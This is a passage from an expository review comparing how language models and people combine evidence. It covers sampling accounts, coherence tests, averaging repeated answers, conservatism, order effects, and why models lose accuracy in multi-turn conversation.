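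Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, devised a way to detect models that are not sampling. They told a model how many of ten coin tosses had landed heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 tosses. They then simulated ten new tosses of a coin with the predicted bias, showed the model the result, and repeated these steps many times. If the model draws its answers from a Bayesian posterior, the starting result should eventually stop affecting its predictions. If it only repeats the proportion it has just seen, the results drift until all ten tosses are heads or all are tails, and then stay there. Starting from three heads, such a model would end at all heads 30% of the time.

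GPT-4o-mini closely followed the second pattern, even at a temperature of 1. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B, the starting result eventually made no difference, which Cui and Yu interpret as evidence of random sampling. However, the starting result would also eventually make no difference for a model that always moved the observed proportion slightly towards one half, because the simulated tosses are random. The method can therefore rule out this kind of sampling but cannot confirm it.

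### Errors that persist when the question changes

If incoherence came from independent random samples, it should mostly cancel out over repeated questions. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested something close to this with seven recent models. Each problem gives a model a set of records and asks for several probabilities in separate prompts. One problem concerns whether a textile plant will close. Several news sources have reported on it, and their track records suggest which are careful. A coherent set of answers must satisfy the law of total probability:

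P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless)

where "careful" and "careless" refer to one of the sources. The correct values for this problem are 0.307 = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374.

Potash measured the gap between the two sides in log-odds, using natural logarithms. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting incoherence. An average over three wordings still contains some random variation, so Potash subtracted a third of the variance between wordings to estimate the lasting incoherence.

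| Model | Average gap | Variation between wordings | Persistent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The persistent part of the error is clearly above zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. It consists mostly of errors in different directions on particular problems, so making the same correction to every answer wouldn't remove it. DeepSeek, for example, was almost exactly right on most problems and consistently wrong on a few. The estimates are rough because they come from only 83 cases in three wordings each.

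Independent noise would not produce these persistent errors. The Bayesian Sampler could produce some, because it pulls every estimate towards one half and these shifts don't cancel in this equation. But in the textile problem, with ten samples and a β of 1, the average estimates would differ by only about 0.04 in log-odds, and no choice of *N* and β would raise this above about 0.07. The persistent errors for DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku are several times larger.

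Longer reasoning did not make answers more coherent either, though one might expect it to if reasoning text supplied additional samples. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent and wrote the least, about 400 to 500 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek wrote about 16,900. Potash also compared different wordings of the same question and found no sign that those with longer reasoning had smaller gaps.

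These results count against the view that models draw a new random sample of the evidence for each answer, but not against the view that they use only part of it. A model that always overlooked the same line in a track record would be incoherent in the same way each time it answered that problem.

### Sampling as a description of behaviour

The best reply to these objections is that sampling may describe how a model behaves without describing what happens inside it. Zhu and Griffiths similarly see Bayesian models in general as describing the goal of a neural network's computation, not its steps. In this view, *N* is an effective sample size that summarises how coherent and how variable a model's answers are, even if the model never draws *N* samples.

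It is reasonable to use the theory this way, provided that the same number of samples (*N*) and the same strength of tendency towards one half (β) account for both the average answer and the spread. Suppose a model's underlying probability for an event is 0.90 and its answers average 0.83. Ten samples with a β of 1 would explain the average, but would also produce a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between answers. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, fitting the formula would require about 625 samples and a β of about 62. A shortage of samples would then no longer explain the error, because the model would have plenty of samples and a very strong tendency towards one half.

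An effective sample size also doesn't show which reports the model used, so one would still have to change them one at a time.

### What averaging can repair

Averaging repeated answers removes only the part of the error that varies between them. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, express this by dividing the error of each answer into three parts: a bias μ that affects all questions, an error that recurs whenever the model answers a particular question, and random variation. The expected squared error of an average of *N* answers is

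μ² + A + B/N

where *A* is the variance of the recurring errors and *B* is the variance of the random part. More answers reduce only the last term.

The study covered 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and 529 questions requiring rough numerical estimates. In the median model, *A* made up 90.6% of the variance *A* + *B*. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been unbiased, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. When copies of a model could see and revise one another's answers over three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93%, but the recurring errors remained almost unchanged. None of the models used a separate reasoning mode, and answers from models that reason at length may vary more.

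How much averaging helps depends on the model. Potash concludes that averaging would help GLM 5.3, whose incoherence varied with the wording, but would not remove Gemini 3.8 Flash's inconsistencies, even though the two models had the same average gap. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports only mixed, modest gains from combining ten runs when four models ranked business ventures.

Asking for several estimates in one response is a poor substitute for separate runs, because each estimate can depend on the earlier ones. In one of Jhang's experiments, asking models for estimates with weights instead of estimates alone raised the error on problems with a known Bayesian answer by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights in the average made almost no difference, so the increase came from asking for them.

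Combining answers from different models can help more than sampling one model repeatedly, because different models' errors are less alike. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best way to use five forecasts was to divide them among four models. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that combining five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with averaging repeated answers from each model alone. But the combination was no better than the best of the five, and no mixture in their study beat the most accurate model.

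In the ten-report test, even if the model drew its evidence at random, the average of its answers would converge to 67% instead of the correct 94%, because each answer reflects only three reports. A majority vote would be better for deciding whether the claim is more likely true than false, since 82% of the random samples favour the claim.

Combining the evidence would be better than combining the answers. One could ask the model in each run to list the reports it considers relevant, then merge the lists and have it answer from the merged list. If each run independently found three of the ten, the chance of missing a given report would be 17% after five runs and 3% after ten. This works only if the omissions are random. If the model overlooks the lease amendment in every run because it shares no words with the question, the merged list won't include it.

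## Where does the comparison with human updating fail?

Theories about human sampling can describe some of the errors that language models make, but people and models may make the same error for different reasons. Someone who reads a long file usually forms an opinion, remembers a few details and forgets most of the wording. A language model normally still has every page in its context when it answers a question about the file. If both give too much weight to the first page, the person may have forgotten the other pages, while the model has failed to use text that was still in its context.

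### Conservatism

In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards tested how people revise their beliefs by showing them poker chips drawn from one of two bags, one 70% red and the other 70% blue. Suppose the bags start out equally likely, and 12 draws with replacement produce eight red chips and four blue ones. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the odds should become (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. People typically answered between 70% and 80%. An answer of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, which gives the chips about a third of their proper weight on the log-odds scale. Psychologists call this underweighting of evidence *conservatism*.

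Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found something similar. They had 240 people work with a simulated AI assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the assistant had been right and estimated how accurate it would be in future. The researchers compared these estimates with

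(S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

where *p* is the participant's estimate before the task, *S* is the number of past trials that this estimate is worth, and *c* and *f* count the assistant's correct and incorrect answers. If *p* is 70% and *S* is 10, one correct answer should raise the estimate to 73%, and one mistake should lower it to 64%. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

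*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), in which the same researchers reanalyzed the data, found that 67.3% of the changes behind that average were exactly zero. The slope of participants' changes against the correct changes was 0.494 overall, where 1 would be perfect, but 0.949 among the estimates that did change. A model of belief revision by Henckel and colleagues has the same two steps, predicting first whether a stated belief will change and then, if it does, by how much.

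Selecting the estimates that changed favours larger changes, so the higher slope doesn't prove that people are nearly Bayesian whenever they update. Someone who repeats an estimate may still have learned something. In the example above, a person who rounds to the nearest ten would still report 70% after a correct answer. Estimates were more likely to change when they were further from the outcome.

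People tend to update too little on new evidence (conservatism), but some language models update far too much. Qwen3-30B did this when it judged biology experiments without writing out its reasoning.

### The belief-adjustment model

In *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to explain why the order of the evidence affects people's conclusions. Their *belief-adjustment model* assumes that people keep one number, their current degree of belief, and adjust it as they go:

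Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ [s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ is the belief after *k* pieces of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(xₖ) is how the person rates the latest piece. R is the reference point the rating is compared with, and wₖ is the weight of the adjustment.

When people judge whether evidence speaks for or against a claim, R is 0 and s(xₖ) runs from −1 to 1. The weight depends on the current belief, Sₖ₋₁. In the simplest case, it is Sₖ₋₁ for evidence against the claim and 1 − Sₖ₋₁ for evidence in favour, so opposing evidence lowers a belief more when it is strong, and supporting evidence raises it more when it is weak.

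In the dispute over the notice letter, the neighbour's statement doubles the odds that the letter went out on time and the diary entry halves them, so together they should leave the probability at 50%. A person might rate the statement +1/3 and the diary entry −1/3.

| Order | Start | After the first piece | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then diary | 50% | 67% | 44% |
| Diary, then statement | 50% | 33% | 56% |

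After one piece of evidence, the person's estimate matches Bayes' rule exactly. The person then adjusts too much for the second piece, so whichever piece comes last has more influence. This is called a *recency* effect. In a *primacy* effect, early evidence has more influence.

Hogarth and Einhorn predicted which effect would occur when the evidence is mixed.

| When people give their judgment | Short series | Long series |
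|---|---|---|
| After every piece | Recency | Shift towards primacy |
| Once at the end, simple evidence | Primacy | Shift towards primacy |
| Once at the end, complex evidence | Recency | Shift towards primacy |

People who give a single judgment about simple evidence form a first impression and then make one adjustment for everything else, which gives the earliest evidence more weight. If the evidence is complex, they have to process it piece by piece, even if they are only asked for a judgment at the end. In a long series, they get tired or stop paying attention, and their later adjustments shrink.

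The formula also allows averaging. If R is the current belief, new evidence pulls that belief towards the evidence's own rating. A juror who is 90% sure of guilt and gives a weight of one half to a weak new clue rated at 60% would drop to 75%, even though the clue points to guilt. The models in the Old Bailey cases may have made the same mistake.

A researcher could fit the formula to a language model's answers, but it would mean something different, because the formula describes a person who has only Sₖ₋₁ left when the next piece arrives. A model reading the last report can still attend to all the earlier ones, and the transformers in the box experiments gathered their evidence only when they reached the question. Asking a model for a judgment after every piece also changes the task, because its earlier judgments become part of its context, but a researcher can undo this change by deleting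 them.

### What lasts from one judgment to the next

The participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment carried their opinion of the assistant from one kind of task to the next, although its accuracy differed between tasks. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. By then, participants probably remembered few of the individual trials.

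A language model's parameters do not change during ordinary use, so it carries no opinion or other information from one conversation to the next unless the software supplies notes or earlier messages. Within a conversation, however, the evidence usually remains available word for word.

| Reader | What remains of earlier evidence | Access to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Person | An impression and some details | By going back to the file |
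| Model, same conversation | The full text | At every token |
| Model after the software has summarised the conversation | The summary | Only if it can search a saved copy |
| Model in a new conversation, with a memory file | Its notes | Only if it can search a saved copy |
| Recurrent layer | A state of fixed size | None, although a hybrid model's other layers can attend to the text |

The last three rows are much closer to the human case. Suppose an assistant reads clause 14 on Monday and saves the note "tenant must give ninety days". On Tuesday, in a new conversation, it reads the amendment to "the period in clause 14". It has the conclusion but not the wording behind it, so unless it looks up the lease, it has to guess whether ninety days was the period in clause 14. A summary can also distort a model's estimate of how much evidence it has, as it did with the coin tosses.

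These differences matter when people and models show similar effects of position. People who hear a list of words tend to recall the beginning and end best, and some models use the beginning and end of their context best. In 1966, Glanzer and Cunitz had people count aloud for 30 seconds before recalling a list, and the advantage of the last few words disappeared. A 30-second pause has no effect on a language model, since only additional text changes its context. In transformers, the causal mask, residual connections, position encodings and training all contribute to the effect of position, and none of these involves forgetting.

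The two curves might still share a more general explanation. Salvatore and colleagues' GPT-2 models developed a U-shaped curve when they were trained to recall both whole lists and the most recent items. If human memory has adapted to a similar mixture of demands, people and models could have developed the same curve through different mechanisms.

### The same task, whole or in pieces

Conversations provide a good test of these differences because the information arrives gradually, as it does in studies of human belief, but the model can reread all of it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 tasks with complete instructions and divided the instructions into pieces. One of the tasks asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In pieces, it becomes:

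- How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?
- He's preparing for a snowball fight with his sister.
- He can make 20 snowballs per hour.
- He's trying to get to 60 total.
- The problem is that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

The answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting. A model that answers before it reads about the melting will give three hours.

The researchers presented each task in three ways: as the original instructions, as a single message listing all the pieces, and as a conversation in which a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. They tested 15 models and ran each version ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows the average scores of two of the strongest models.

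| Task | GPT-4.1: original | List | Conversation | Gemini 2.5 Pro: original | List | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
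| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower in conversation than with the original instructions. When given the reworded instructions as a list, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The two models that wrote reasoning text, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

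Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini's translations of a German document scored about as well when the models received it two sentences at a time as when they received it whole. Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation without changing what came before, whereas the detail about the melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

Forgetting might explain such a drop in a person, but it can't explain the model's, because by the last message the conversation contains the same information as the list. Laban and colleagues also had the simulated user restate all the pieces in one final message after conversations on four of the tasks. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received only the list. The remaining gap of 14 points must come from the conversation before the final message.

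### Lost ability and lost reliability

A model's average score can fall because it stops being able to solve some tasks or because it solves them less reliably. Suppose a model scores 90% on ten tasks when it receives each one all at once, and 60% when each is spread over a conversation. In conversation, it might solve six of the tasks every time and never solve the other four. Or it might still be able to solve nine of them, but succeed in only six or seven of every ten attempts at each.

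To distinguish these cases, Laban and colleagues defined a model's *aptitude* on a task as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its *unreliability* as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst attempts at the same task were about 50 points apart. So the models could usually still solve the task, but they often failed to.

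Some of this variation starts with token sampling, and the conversation then amplifies it. With the temperature at zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points when it received the original instructions but about 30 points in conversation, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Models can still vary slightly at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply changes the context for every later one. Unlike random error in sampling evidence, an early mistake of this kind doesn't average out over the rest of the conversation.

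The size of the drop in real conversations is uncertain. The simulated user always supplies everything the model needs, and never gets confused or changes its mind. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add that a model gets credit for its best attempt in the conversation, but gets only one attempt at the original instructions. These features should make the test easier than real use. On the other hand, few people withhold information so systematically. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) reports the same kind of drop for questions that require several steps, but its simulated user is told to be "inherently lazy" and give as little information as possible. Still, the drop doesn't depend on dividing a task very finely, since it appeared with only two pieces in an experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

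### Newer models and training

The problem is somewhat smaller in newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban and his team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found that accuracy dropped 33%, compared with 39% before. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Other groups have found similar effects. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 60% of the score they reached with the list. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues ran Laban and colleagues' tasks on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The drop varied by model and task, and models that did better on complete instructions were not necessarily more robust in conversation.

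Training can remove much of the drop, at least in a small model. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to wait until it had enough information and then answer as it would have if given the whole task at once. Its score in conversation rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The model's architecture stayed the same, so its low score before training came largely from learned habits, such as answering too early. People's forgetting is presumably much harder to remove through training.

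### A model's own earlier answers

Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely too much on that solution in later replies. They also found that models gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in the middle.

Researchers can test the influence of the earlier replies by removing them. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), this restored part of the lost performance on mathematics problems, and the models that recovered had often been confused by their earlier replies. Li and colleagues replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged, and had the model generate its last reply again. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100 across 2,973 conversations. The gain doesn't seem to come from shortening the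 context. In a smaller set of 264 conversations, scores rose by 6.9 points with the short replacement and by 6.8 points when the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original reply.

The average gain is small, perhaps because the earlier replies can also be useful. If a model asks whether the melting rate is constant and the user says "yes", deleting the question makes the answer meaningless. Li and colleagues therefore also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than with complete instructions. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final answer, but most replacements changed nothing. That figure overstates the effect of any one reply, since they tried about six replacements per conversation and a model may do better on a second attempt anyway. They also reran a subset of the Qwen3-14B conversations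 without any edit, and replacing a reply helped more than rerunning alone.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of a model's own answer in a simpler setting. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city, gave it advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and then asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blank. The model could see its first answer in half of the cases, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx".

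| Condition | Changed its answer, first answer visible | Changed its answer, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Opposing advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |

When the advice was blank and the first answer was visible, the model never changed its answer. In a separate test with very easy questions, it corrected a planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not merely copying what it saw. When the researchers told the model that the first answer came from another model, seeing that answer no longer made a difference, and the model changed its answer in about a third of cases either way.

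The model also overreacted to disagreement. With its first answer hidden, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule required after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. A shift 2.58 times as large lowers its confidence to 37%, so it switches. GPT-4o also overreacted to opposing advice, and both GPT-4o and o1-preview were more likely to keep their first answer when they could see it. All of these models are now old.

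One of the closer similarities between people and models is that both favour options they have chosen. Kumaran and colleagues cite evidence that people, like models, favour an option less when someone else chose it. In one study, people judged which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction, and their estimates leaned towards their first judgment.

However, someone who has forgotten the evidence has a good reason to trust an earlier conclusion, because it may be the best remaining record of that evidence. Gemma did not have this reason, since the question was still in its context and its parameters had not changed. Favoring an earlier answer would be more reasonable in a system that deletes reasoning text between messages, where that answer may be all that remains of a long calculation. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that people and models both try to stay consistent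 with themselves. A simpler possible explanation for models is that speakers in training text usually stand by what they have just said, and models learn to do the same by predicting that text.

A model's earlier answers can also affect its later ones, so the order of questions can matter. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked about a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Told that one of them had recently performed surgery, the models estimated the chance that this person was the doctor. They also estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, either before that question or after it, with half of the conversations in each order. The order affected the answers of GPT-4o (r = 0.54) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (r = 0.74) more than it affected people's (r = 0.33). Claude put the chance at 100% in all 210 conversations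 where it estimated the surgery rates first, and its median answer was 95% when it estimated them last.

Claude and GPT-4o almost always said that no nurses perform surgery. If that were true, 100% would be the correct answer, so Claude seems to have followed its own earlier statement exactly. This is coherent, but it makes the final answer depend on a dubious estimate.

### People and models at the same game

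Few studies have given people and language models the same task and measured how each combines evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) did this with a four-button game. Each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to say which button is biased. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds.

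A red result multiplies the odds of the pressed button over any other by 1.8, and a green one divides them by 5, so one green outweighs two reds. If the first two presses of button A show red, its probability rises from 25% to 52%. If the next press of A shows green, the probability drops to 18%. The best strategy is to always press the most probable available button and choose the most probable one at the end, which succeeds in 67.8% of games.

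The 46 people who finished all 100 of their games succeeded about 61% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about equally well. The researchers calculated how often each player would have succeeded by making the best final choice from the results they had collected. The gap between that rate and 67.8% measures how much the player lost in gathering evidence, and the gap between that rate and their actual success rate measures how much they lost in combining it.

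With extended reasoning, several models combined evidence as well as people or better. All the models were worse than people at gathering it, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one of the conditions tested. In the eight models tested both with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning reduced the loss from combining evidence by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from gathering it by only 3.0. Extended reasoning also helped models benefit from longer games. With it, their success rate was on average 40 points higher in 15-round games than in 2-round games, compared with about 3 points higher for models that had to answer in a single token. So models do seem to resemble people in their ability to combine many small pieces of evidence, but only if they write out their reasoning.

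Guiomar and colleagues also fitted one formula to people and models, with a parameter β for the weight of older results. If β is positive, a result that is *a* rounds old has a weight of exp(−β × a), which produces recency. With a β of 0.1, a result from ten rounds ago has 37% of the weight of the latest one. If β is negative, each new result gets less weight than the one before, which produces primacy. Extended reasoning moved the models' fitted parameters closer to those of people. However, a positive β could mean forgetting in a person, while in a model whose context contains the whole game, it can only mean that older results count for less.

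### Reading times

People tend to spend longer on words that are hard to predict, so researchers can use a language model's *surprisal* (−log p, where p is the probability the model gives a word) to predict reading times. Larger models predict text better, but their surprisal often fits reading times worse. One explanation is that larger models store more facts than readers know and retain the preceding text perfectly.

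Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, limited GPT-2 to 28 different context lengths, from 1 to 1,023 tokens, and tested how well the resulting surprisal predicted reading times in four collections of English texts. On most measures, the fit reached a small peak at 2 to 4 tokens, got worse as the context grew towards 20, and then improved again. It was best at 500 to 1,000 tokens.

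Kajikawa and colleagues' U-shaped curve shows how closely a model's predictions match human readers as the amount of text available to the model changes, whereas the one in *Lost in the Middle* shows how a model's accuracy depends on the position of a passage. Kajikawa and colleagues interpret their curve as the combined effect of readers' limited memory for exact wording and their longer-lasting understanding of what the text is about. GPT-2 can't take in more than 1,024 tokens, and most of the texts were about that long or shorter, so the study can't show whether the fit would keep improving with more text.

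To find out why distant text helps, the researchers replaced repeated mentions of people and things with pronouns. In "Mary pushed Sue. The poor girl…", most readers understand that the girl is Sue, which makes the next words easier to predict. Obscuring such connections removed 20% to 40% of the benefit of a long context, substantially more than a control change did. Both GPT-2's predictions and people's reading times therefore seem to depend on who and what the text has already mentioned. The similarity is limited, though. A long context made names much easier for GPT-2 to predict, and helped with names more than with any other kind of word, but it did not reliably improve predictions of how long people spent reading them.
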